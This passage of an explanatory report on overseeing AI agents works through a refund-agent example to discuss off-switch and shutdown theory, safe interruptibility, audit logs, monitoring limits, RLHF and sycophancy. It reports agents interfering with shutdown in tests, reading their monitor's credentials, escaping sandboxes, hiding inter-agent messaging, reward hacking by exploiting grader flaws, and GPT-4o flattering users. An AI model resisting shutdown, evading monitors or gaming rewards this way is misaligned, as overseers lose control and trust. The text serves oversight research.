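For agents, the overall pattern was reversed, with the technology missing in 30 of 35 cases and the authority in only five. This supports the precedence claim, since a regulator can grant authority quickly once it sees a need, whereas engineers may need months to build a missing capacity. But the evidence is thin. Of those 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents, which is too few to show much about refund agents.

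The study has other weaknesses, most of which Perez acknowledges. It covers only reported incidents, and a built-in cut-off that works within seconds may leave nothing to report, so the figure of 32 does not show that such cut-offs are ineffective. The 80% figure depends on his definition of a stop, which excludes withdrawing an agent after the harm is done. For example, he counted no stop when a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall and continued its patrol, although the mall took its robots out of service within days.

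The classifications are uncertain too. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Adjusted for chance agreement, the scores were 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. His rule that deepfakes and similar content count as cases of missing authority accounts for much of the difference between the first three rows of the table and the last. The finding that people usually don't stop harmful systems is more reliable, since 83% of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically had no stop.

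Perez classed only two of the 1,213 incidents as a system resisting a stop. A driverless taxi in San Francisco pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is a clear case of an agent trying to keep itself running. Researchers worry about that possibility for theoretical reasons, and because several leading models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms in controlled tests, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown.

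### The off-switch game

An agent can resist being stopped even if it has no survival instinct. If its goal is to pay refunds, it can't pay them while it is switched off, so disabling the switch may serve the goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Off-Switch Game* that uncertainty about what people want would give an agent a reason to leave the switch alone.

In their game, an agent is considering an action worth U to a human, where U is positive if the action would help her and negative if it would harm her. The human knows U, but the agent has only a range of guesses. The agent's objective is to do whatever is best for the human. It can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the agent off.

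If the agent waits, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result is therefore U or zero, whichever is larger, which mathematicians write as max(U, 0). The agent does not know U, so it considers the average over its guesses, E[max(U, 0)]. For every possible U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as zero. The same must hold for the averages:

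**E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)**

The right-hand side is the most the agent can expect if it decides alone, acting when the average of U is positive and switching itself off when it is not. Waiting for the human is never worse, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative, because the human's decision then gives it information it lacks.

Suppose the refund agent is about to approve a disputed claim. It estimates an 80% chance that approval would keep a good customer, worth $100 to the firm, and a 20% chance that the claim is part of a fraud that would cost $300. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $300 = $20 on average. If the agent waits, a manager who knows whether the claim is fraudulent will block it if it is, so waiting is worth 0.8 × $100 = $80. The agent therefore does $60 better on average by leaving the manager able to switch it off.

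The result weakens if the manager makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth $80 − $140e, because she sometimes blocks a good refund and sometimes allows a fraud. That still beats acting alone unless she is wrong more than 43% of the time. But if the agent is 99% sure that the claim is genuine, acting is worth $96 and waiting is worth $99 − $102e, so the agent should bypass any manager who is wrong more than 3% of the time. If the agent is completely certain, waiting for a manager who makes any mistakes at all is worse than acting alone.

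This is the right conclusion for some machines. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. The danger is overconfidence. If the agent estimates the risk of fraud at 1% when it is really 20%, it will bypass a manager who is wrong only 5% of the time, even though waiting for her would have been worth $73, compared with $20 for acting alone.

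The original paper analysed human error only under particular assumptions about the agent's beliefs and the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes and finds that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics.

Two further gaps are harder to close. In the game, the agent can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, investigate and decide for itself. The game also assumes the agent wants what is best for the human. If an agent only wants to maximise the number of refunds it pays, the manager's opinion of a refund gives it no reason to wait.

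Developers cannot solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an underconfident agent is ineffective. It would ask the manager about every refund, so the firm would have little use for it.

### What an agent learns from being stopped

A separate problem arises if an agent keeps learning while people interrupt it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and each time someone shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The average reward for a trip outside falls from 1 to 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Its owner only meant to keep it dry and still wanted it to carry boxes. By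 the same process, a robot might learn to disable its shutdown button.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They proved that some common learning methods already have this property. Q-learning, for example, calculates an action's value from its reward plus the value of the best action available next, even if the agent does something else. An interruption doesn't change which actions were available, so the action that led to it keeps its value. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forced it. A Sarsa agent therefore learns to avoid interruptions, but a simple modification to the method fixes this.

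The proof covers even an ideal agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment, which counters the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent must come to resist shutdown. But its conditions are demanding. For Q-learning, the world must have a finite number of situations, and the agent must try every action repeatedly in each one. The bias from interruptions disappears only over time. To let the agent explore enough, the stop button must also fail sometimes during early learning, and less often later. The shoe firm could not accept an unreliable button on its payment system, though a developer might accept one in a simulation.

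The result also concerns only what an agent learns from interruptions. An agent that can reason might work out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, even if nobody had ever stopped it.

### The shutdown problem

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley studies agents that reason in this way and can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. He proves that such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without the press, and will reliably cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

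The assumptions are fairly modest. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they include that the agent's preferences are consistent and don't depend on which other options are available, that it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and that it plans by reasoning backwards from its later choices. An agent that satisfies the assumptions will leave the button alone only if it has no preference about whether the button is pressed. That is hard to arrange, because a useful agent must have preferences about outcomes. The shoe firm wants an agent that prefers paid refunds to unpaid ones, and a running agent can pay more refunds than one that is switched off.

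According to Perez's summary of Thornley's other theorems, an agent may interfere with the shutdown button even when it has to give something up to do so, and some qualities that make agents useful also strengthen the incentive to interfere. Patience is one such quality, because an agent that cares about next month's refunds almost as much as today's has more to lose from a shutdown than one that cares only about today's.

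The theorems do not prove that real agents meet their assumptions, or that an agent with a reason to block the button could do so. For example, a bank can reject the agent's credentials whatever the agent prefers.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that no finite penalty is enough to keep an agent from blocking a shutdown. If the penalty is 1,000 points, for example, the agent will still block the shutdown button for a task worth 2,000. Instead, the agent must put obeying a shutdown command ahead of every other goal. It must also not try to cause a shutdown, and it must remain useful when nobody wants to stop it. Perez notes that this solution still requires the surrounding systems to cope with the shutdown, so the problem of the half-finished payment run remains.

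Thornley proposes training agents to prefer one outcome to another only when they run for the same length of time in both. Such an agent would prefer an hour of correct refunds to an hour of mistakes, but would have no preference between running for an hour and running for a day.

### What training must settle and what can come later

Whether an agent will try to prevent a shutdown depends mainly on its training. Training shapes how the agent weighs its task against a shutdown command, how much confidence it places in its estimate of what people want, and what it has learned from earlier interruptions. The shoe firm can write "allow any shutdown" into the agent's instructions, but it cannot change these dispositions because it does not train the model. The developer can retrain the model later, but until then every customer's agent has the same fault.

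Most of the other safeguards can be added outside the model, after training. The firm can add payment limits, waiting periods, unique references, alerts and an employee with authority to stop the agent. These work with any model, but they must be out of the agent's reach. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents read the credentials for the tool that was monitoring them. If the refund agent can read the password that controls its own payment limit, the limit protects the firm only as long as the agent complies with it.

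A well-trained agent still needs outside controls. *Human Control* (2023) separates an agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which is complete only when any subagents have stopped too. A perfectly obedient agent might stop work while a subagent it started keeps sending payments.

Outside controls become less reliable as agents get better at finding ways around them, so the developers of the most capable models have the strongest reason to settle how the agent responds to shutdown before release. For a refund agent with one payment account, the firm can rely mainly on outside controls, which it can add at any time before it lets the agent send money. If it waits until the double payments begin, the time it spends building the controls adds to the stop latency, and each minute costs $600.

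## What must be recorded from the start

If the shoe firm starts its log a week late, it may never find out what the agent did in that week. With a late off-switch, it could still stop the agent from then on. This is a strong reason to set up audit before the other mechanisms, provided the records contain the answers to questions people later ask.

### Audit and its neighbours

An audit is an examination, after the event, of the records of what an agent did. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give it three tasks: to reconstruct what happened, to check it against a stated rule and to establish who or what was responsible. People often confuse it with other kinds of scrutiny:

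- **Evaluation** tests an agent before it does the work. The shoe firm can give its agent fifty invented complaints and count the mistakes, but the score won't tell it what happened to a real complaint in March.
- **Monitoring** watches an agent while it acts, so that someone can intervene. An alert for two payments on one order is monitoring.
- **Explanation** gives a reason for an action. The agent will write one on request, and it may be wrong.

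After its July incidents, Anthropic added both monitoring and audit to its tests. For monitoring, it built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also searched the stored transcripts of recent tests for earlier escapes, which is an audit even though software read them.

An internal review is usually quick, because the firm already has the records and knows the business. But a customer who disputes a refund has no reason to trust the firm's account of its own log. Outsiders need the right to see the records and some way to check that they are complete and unaltered.

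### A wrong refund and three agents

Suppose the shoe firm divides the work among three agents. An intake agent reads and summarises the customer's message, a decision agent sets the refund, and a payment agent sends the money. A customer who bought three pairs of shoes at $40 each writes that one pair has a split sole. The firm owes her $40 but pays her $120.

A manager works backwards from the payment. The payment agent sent $120 because the decision agent told it to. The decision agent had read only a summary of the customer's message, "shoes arrived with split soles". The intake agent's record contains both the message and the summary, so the manager can see that the summary left out the words "one pair". She tells the intake agent to pass on the original message in future. Without these records, she might have rewritten the refund policy even though there was nothing wrong with it.

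Each part of the record answers a different question:

| Part of the record | What it shows here | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | The intake agent was running an update installed that morning | Did the update cause the error, and which other refunds did it affect? |
| Authority | The payment agent could send up to $100 alone and needed an employee's approval above that | Was the agent allowed to make this payment? |
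| What it had read | The decision agent saw the summary but not the message | Did it misjudge the claim, or did it receive a false account of the claim? |
| What it did | The payment agent sent $120 to a particular account | How much money went where? |
| What followed | The bank rejected the first transfer and accepted the second | Did the customer receive the money once, twice or not at all? |
| Who approved | An employee approved $120 for this order two minutes before the payment | Did a person agree to this amount, or only to "a refund"? |

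The records also need timestamps and a shared reference number. Without the number, the manager can't match a summary to the payment it led to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for keeping the audit trail coherent to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. It also calls for developers to log the plans an agent rejected.

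Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on information missing from all the relevant records, the log can't show whether the agent obeyed the rule. If the firm logged 100,000 refunds without recording approvals, it still couldn't tell from the log whether employees had approved the large ones. Draft standards don't yet close this gap. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, note that the minimum audit fields in one draft internet standard include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient.

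People can disagree about blame even when the records are complete. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a study of failures in groups of agents, places the failure at the step after which no feasible continuation can succeed, and holds the agent acting at that step responsible. By this definition, the intake agent did not cause the wrong refund, because the employee who approved it could still have caught the mistake. But a manager who wants to prevent a repeat would start with the summary.

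### Agents that nobody registered

Many firms track their agents in a register, where someone approves each agent before it starts work. This suits software that runs for months, but an agent may exist only for a single task, and anyone who can call a model through its API can create one. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that people will therefore skip manual registration, or run their agents outside the system if registration delays them.

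Suppose the payment agent handles a Monday backlog by starting five helpers, each of which runs for forty seconds and uses the payment agent's digital key. One helper pays the wrong account. The register still lists three approved agents, and the log attributes the payment to the payment agent, whose own instructions may be correct. An inspector who checked the register on Sunday and Tuesday would see nothing wrong.

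Registration also happens too early to determine what an approved agent will do. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an agent may take different steps each time it does the same task, and that an agent able to run code can write itself new tools.

Oswal and Cadeddu, who work for a company that builds controls for agents, propose identifying each running copy of an agent automatically. When a copy starts, the platform checks facts that the copy cannot set, such as where it is running and under which account, and issues it a credential that expires within minutes. The log can then record which helper made the payment. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft internet standard, likewise requires a unique identifier for every agent.

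As a shortcut, some firms give an agent an employee's login. The logs then record the agent's actions under the employee's name, so nobody can separate them from her own.

The log also needs to show which agent started the helper and why. Nian and colleagues found this harder to capture. Their recording tool identifies the agent that made a call, but only part of the chain of agents and people behind it. The problem is worse when the chain crosses company boundaries. In July 2026, Hugging Face could describe the intrusion but could not say whose agents were responsible.

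None of this catches an agent that never asks for a credential. To find such agents, Oswal and Cadeddu suggest comparing the agents that appear in a firm's code, on its servers and among its credentials. A credential in use that matches nothing in the code deserves attention. They have written the code-scanning software, but it does not yet run in their product.

### Who writes the log

The refund agent's log is weak evidence if the agent writes it. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent's log records that someone clicked a confirmation in its chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim.

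Proving the claim true is much harder, because the firm would have to account for every email, including any that the agent failed to log. Zhao and colleagues show why the agent's own log can't prove it. In one possible history, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In another, it also sends an unapproved email and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, so a method that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both. "True" would be wrong for the second history and "false" would be wrong for the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

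Signing a log does not reveal omissions. Many systems sign each entry and add a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an entry later breaks the chain, but never writing it does not. In an experiment cited by Zhao and colleagues, researchers tampered with records 28 times by omitting or inventing entries. A chained log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of these changes, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

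The shoe firm already has an outside record of its payments, the bank statement. It should compare the statement with the agent's log, looking for payments that the agent did not log and logged payments that the bank never made. For emails or changes to the order database, the firm would have to create a second record, for example by sending every email through a server that keeps its own log.

Outsiders also face the problem that the firm controls the log. Oswal and Cadeddu let customers export signed records and check them without using the supplier's systems. They admit that someone with access to both the database and the signing key could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only someone with an earlier copy would notice, so a firm that expects disputes should regularly give copies to an outside party.

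### Why records have the strongest claim to come first

A firm that starts logging late has a permanent gap in its records. Investigators can combine whatever evidence survives, but as Nian and colleagues point out, they cannot add fields that nobody captured or make an unprotected record trustworthy in retrospect. By contrast, a firm that adds a payment limit late suffers some harm in the meantime, but the limit then works as well as if it had always been there.

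In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file and returned its contents without leaving an entry in the audit log, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher had pointed out the errors a year earlier and that Microsoft did not plan to inform its customers, whose logs may have been wrong for months. Correcting the software does not restore the missing entries, so these customers still cannot tell from their logs which files people had read through Copilot before the correction.

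A log that works on the first day can also fail later. Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, did not record certain changes to agents for about four weeks in August and September 2025. Microsoft fixed the fault, but two of the four affected event types then became unreliable again.

Other traces can sometimes fill a gap in the logs. The bank statement would show the $120 even if the firm had logged nothing, but not the lost words "one pair". *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a way to work out which agent wrote which part of a text after the logs have gone. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text fragments correctly, but only 22% to 24% when all the agents' identifiers were removed. The method depends on a statistical signal that the agents embed as they write, so somebody has to set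 it up in advance too.

The argument for logging is about what people can recover, not about logs being more important than switches. A fast agent also needs its limit and its switch on the first day, because a log cannot stop a payment.

### Logs that nobody reads

Keeping records achieves little if nobody looks at them. At ten refunds a minute each, the three agents would write 43,200 records a day. At five kilobytes per record, a year of records would take up about 79 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. But if each record took a minute to read, the firm would need 90 people reading eight hours a day to get through them all.

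Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, describe how hard it can be to follow even one task. Five agents asked to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words.

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents can do ordinary research tasks properly. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. A refund agent could similarly pay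 the right amount after reading the wrong order, and a check of the amounts alone would miss the error.

The laboratory's experience also shows the limits of watching and instructing an agent:

- **Monitoring** depends on knowing what to look for. The lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate as it walks, to check that an analysis made sense. But one programming language counts from zero and another from one, so an agent moving data between them could attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looked plausible.
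- **Steering**, which means setting an agent's instructions and limits before it starts, involves a compromise. With sparse instructions the agent did slightly worse. Detailed instructions cost more to run, and the researchers worried that they would give away the solution and spoil the test.

Passi and Singh conclude that a person overseeing an agent can intervene successfully only if that person understands the agent, sees the relevant parts of its work and can control it. Their evidence comes mainly from one laboratory, whose researchers mostly examined runs afterwards, so it illustrates the difficulty of live monitoring but does not measure it.

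AI can now do much of the work of reading transcripts. In a later search of its stored transcripts, Anthropic used a simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. Such searches can miss affected transcripts, and SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic's first review, in July, overlooked a separate batch of them.

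Automatic checks can also fail unnoticed. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that a program meant to verify their records checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. A firm can guard against this by planting a faulty refund now and then to see whether anyone finds it.

So the objection is right that an unread log does not protect anyone at the time. The victims in Anthropic's case got no benefit from transcripts that no one read for months, but Anthropic could still search those transcripts once it knew what to look for.

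### Cost, privacy and reasons

Recording each action need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues tested a tool that checks every action against the firm's rules and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. It also wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. The researchers had built the tool, and nobody outside the group had repeated the test.

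Oswal and Cadeddu report that an agent connected to their system needs several times as much code as one without it, although later agents can reuse most of that code. If the system fails, every connected agent has to stop because each action requires permission first. A firm that only wants records can avoid this problem.

Privacy is a more serious problem. A full record of a refund includes the customer's name, her complaint and her bank account, and anyone who steals the log gets all of them. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with the duty to keep no more personal data than necessary, but offer no worked-out solution. For actions that their system does not recognise, Oswal and Cadeddu store only the names of the details, not their values, so the record of an unrecognised refund would show that it had an amount but not that the amount was $120.

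The shoe firm has to choose what to give up before it knows which disputes will arise. It could keep the amount and the order number, restrict access to the customer's message and delete the message once the complaints period ends. It could also replace attached photographs with digital fingerprints. With a fingerprint, the firm could confirm that a photograph someone produces later is the original, but it could not recover a lost one.

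Records may also show what an agent did without showing why. Saving the model's written reasoning gives investigators useful leads, but Passi and Singh warn that it can be inaccurate or deceptive in ways that are hard to detect. A record of what the agent read is often better evidence. With that record, the manager could give the decision agent the same summary a hundred times and count how often it refunds the whole order. Because agents vary from run to run, this would show how likely the mistake was, but it would not show exactly what happened the first time.

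### Deciding what to record before knowing what matters

Opponents of early rules can reasonably say that nobody knows at the start which details will matter. Kaptein and colleagues give an example of a leak that a sensible log could miss. Reading a confidential database and sending an outside email may each be within the rules, but an agent that does the first and then the second may have leaked the data, and a log designed around emails would not show it.

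The records should include each step's full inputs and outputs where privacy allows, so that people can later use them to answer new questions. A firm can also learn from what its agents attempt. Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses any action that nobody has defined and records the attempt, so the operator can see what to define next. The system also keeps every old version of a definition, so that an auditor can tell what a log entry meant when the agent made it.

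The first log will still omit some information, and the firm will never recover what went unrecorded before it noticed the gap. That is a reason to start with few refunds and improve the log as the number grows. Running the agent without a log until the design is perfect would lose far more information.

### What developers disclose

A firm that buys an agent depends on its supplier for much of this, and little information is public. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues selected 30 agents from 95 candidates and looked for 45 pieces of information about each. They used websites, documentation, published papers and demonstrations, but did not test the agents themselves. A second researcher checked every entry.

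Eight of the 45 items concerned safety. Across the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Business products had the largest share of gaps, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself, not just the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

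The findings on records and control were mixed:

| Feature | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed record of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool use | 6 |
| No monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop it, although it acts autonomously | 4 |
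| Published, stable identifiers that let a website recognise the agent | 7 |

Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its requests to websites, which lets a site prove afterwards that the agent sent them. Six agents presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers.

A developer with an empty entry may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private, or published them in a language other than English or Mandarin. The researchers wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" when they had confirmed that a feature did not exist. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The index also describes products as they stood on 31 December 2025, and some will have changed.

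A filled entry also doesn't prove that a feature works, since a documented stop button may fail. The gaps do show how little an outsider can check. A customer who receives the wrong refund has only the public information, whereas the shoe firm can ask its supplier for more before it signs the contract. Passi and Singh advise firms to require access to incident logs, independent assessment and a fixed period for keeping records as conditions of buying an agent, so that they don't depend on the supplier's goodwill after something goes wrong.

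## How early human judgements shape a model in training

Long before the shoe firm buys its refund agent, people compare many of the underlying model's answers and mark the better ones. Those judgements affect how the agent treats the firm's customers, and the firm cannot revise them because it does not train the model. If the first judgements fix a model's behaviour permanently, a working feedback mechanism has to exist before training begins, but if developers can easily retrain the model later, they can wait to learn from its use what they should have rewarded.

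### From a judgement to a behaviour

Developers shape a model's conduct partly through reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which behaviour that earns a reward becomes more frequent. In a computer game, the score can serve as the reward. No formula measures how good a reply to an angry customer is, so developers derive the reward from people's choices:

1. The model writes two replies to the same message.
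2. A person chooses the better reply.
3. A second model, called the reward model, gives each reply a score. Training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices as well as possible.
4. The developer trains the first model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

The steps then repeat with new replies. The reward model can score millions of replies that nobody reads, so each human choice affects far more than the two replies the rater compared.

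This formula turns the scores into a prediction:

**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))**

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, and exp is the exponential function. The result depends only on the gap between the scores, and is 50% when they are equal.

Suppose a customer complains about a split sole. Reply A asks for a photograph before paying, and reply B pays at once. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 would choose A.

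If a rater then chooses B, training raises B's score and lowers A's. The strength of this push is proportional to the probability the reward model had given the rejected reply, which is 0.73 if the rater chooses B and 0.27 if she chooses A as expected. The surprising choice therefore pushes the scores about 2.7 times as hard.

### What 900 comparisons taught a robot

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. People can easily recognise a backflip, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards one. The researchers watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again.

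The method also worked on eight standard robot tasks, with contractors supplying most of the judgements. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as those trained on the tasks' real scores. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model scored the rest.

A mistaken judgement spreads just as widely. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless raters by assuming one choice in ten is random. In the split-sole example, this would lower the predicted support for reply A from 73% to 71%, and no prediction could exceed 95%. This assumption accounts for random slips but not for a mistake that most raters share. If raters consistently prefer the agent that pays at once because it seems friendlier, the reward model will learn that preference accurately.

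Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the human judgements at the start of training, and the agents did badly. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Raters who judge an untrained agent see only a beginner's play. As the agent improves, it reaches situations unlike any that people have judged, and the reward model's scores for those situations are unreliable. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

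The researchers asked for more human feedback early in training. They halved the rate of questions each time the number of training steps doubled, so the period between one and two million steps would get about as many comparisons as the period between two and four million. For the Atari games, they also trained the reward model for a while before the agent began to learn, to reduce the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy" (a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions).

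### Why the order of judgements can matter

The reward model in this method is fitted to all the comparisons collected so far, so it gives the first judgements no special weight. Order still matters because the agent's behaviour determines what people judge next.

Suppose the refund agent starts training by asking for a photograph half the time and paying at once the other half. The developer shows raters two of its replies to each complaint. About half of the pairs contain one reply of each kind, so a thousand pairs give about 500 comparisons between asking and paying. If the first few raters happen to prefer instant payment and training quickly raises its share to 99%, only about 2% of pairs (2 × 0.99 × 0.01) will contain both kinds. The next thousand pairs will then give only about 20 useful comparisons, and most raters who would have preferred the photograph request will never see one.

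Developers can work around this by making the agent try unlikely actions or by writing examples of the missing behaviour themselves. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of video clips on which the models disagreed most, although on some tasks this made the results worse. But if a behaviour has disappeared completely, developers have to notice that it is missing before they can restore it.

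A more severe order effect can arise inside the network. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can learn so much from its first experiences that it can no longer learn properly from later ones. In one experiment, they updated a simulated four-legged robot's network 100,000 times on its first 100 data points alone, then resumed the normal rate of one update per step. After almost a million further steps, the robot had still not recovered.

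In a second experiment, a robot that updated its network nine times per step performed poorly. The researchers gave the record of its experiences to a new robot with an untrained network, which learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The first robot had collected good data but failed because it could not learn from them.

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues periodically erased the last layers of an agent's network, or all of a small network, and let the agent relearn from its saved record. This improved the typical scores of three learning methods by 26% to 34%. Erasing the record as well made performance much worse. The resets worked only because the early data still existed, which gives developers another reason to keep the records that auditors need.

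These experiments are only suggestive for language models. As Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge, no practical system would make so many updates on so little data, and on one of their tasks the ordinary agent did well without any resets. Their agents also started untrained and learned from game scores and simulated movement, whereas a language model has been trained on a vast amount of text before anyone judges its replies.

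### The ratings that made ChatGPT flatter people

Judgements that arrive late can also change a model quickly. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that had been available in ChatGPT for almost a year. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

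OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a model's increased flattery after an update partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new reward, together with other changes in the update, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A change in the reward weights can be enough to produce this effect. Suppose a customer wants a refund for boots he has worn for a year. An honest refusal gets 1.0 from the main reward and 0.2 from customer ratings, while a vague promise to look into it gets 0.6 and 0.8. If ratings count half as much as the main reward, the refusal scores higher, 1.1 to 1.0. If they count equally, the promise scores higher, 1.4 to 1.2, and training will make vague promises more common even though nobody's opinion of either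 reply has changed.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their doubts, and the company launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking launches over such behaviour, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the numbers look good.

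By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could act this fast because it still had that version and did not need to train a new one.

The case is therefore poor evidence that the first judgements a model is trained on have a permanent effect, because these ratings came late, outweighed earlier training within a single update, and lost their influence as soon as OpenAI withdrew that update. It is better evidence that a faulty reward does harm quickly once a model has hundreds of millions of users, and restoring the old version could not help anyone who had already acted on the new one's advice.

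### When cheating earns a reward

Much of the reward in an agent's training comes from programs that check whether the agent completed a task. This makes reward hacking possible, where an agent earns the reward in a way the designers did not intend. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed how it had trained the models involved and found cases in which training had rewarded cheating.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw that let it write files where the library was stored, used this to access the original program, and copied it exactly. It received the reward, so the behaviour became more likely.

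In another task, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had unrestricted control of the computer, used that control to change the time, and again received a reward.

Both rewards depended on the result, however the agent reached it. The human judgement that mattered most here was the design of the task and its grader, which someone settled before the agent started. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks, but that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure every task has a proper solution. Much of the trouble seems to start with such tasks. ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking in July, has 898 tasks, of which 198 have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

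OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run for the model mainly responsible, the agents also increasingly probed their surroundings beyond the limits of their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level in one such run, but more serious ones, such as those sharing prohibited data, became much more common.

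Rewarded habits can also spread to new settings. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes they generalised from this to unofficial channels. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in had trained while agents could misuse the flawed internal service as a message board. After OpenAI repaired the service, agents running on that model found a new way to leave each other messages, so the repair had not removed what the model had learned.

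OpenAI measured these trends afterwards by reviewing the reasoning that models wrote during training, which does not show whether the rewards caused them. A model that grows more skilled will find more flaws whether or not it is rewarded for using them. Training the same model again without those rewards would separate their effect from that of growing skill. The individual examples are harder to dismiss, because in those cases the agent did receive the reward.

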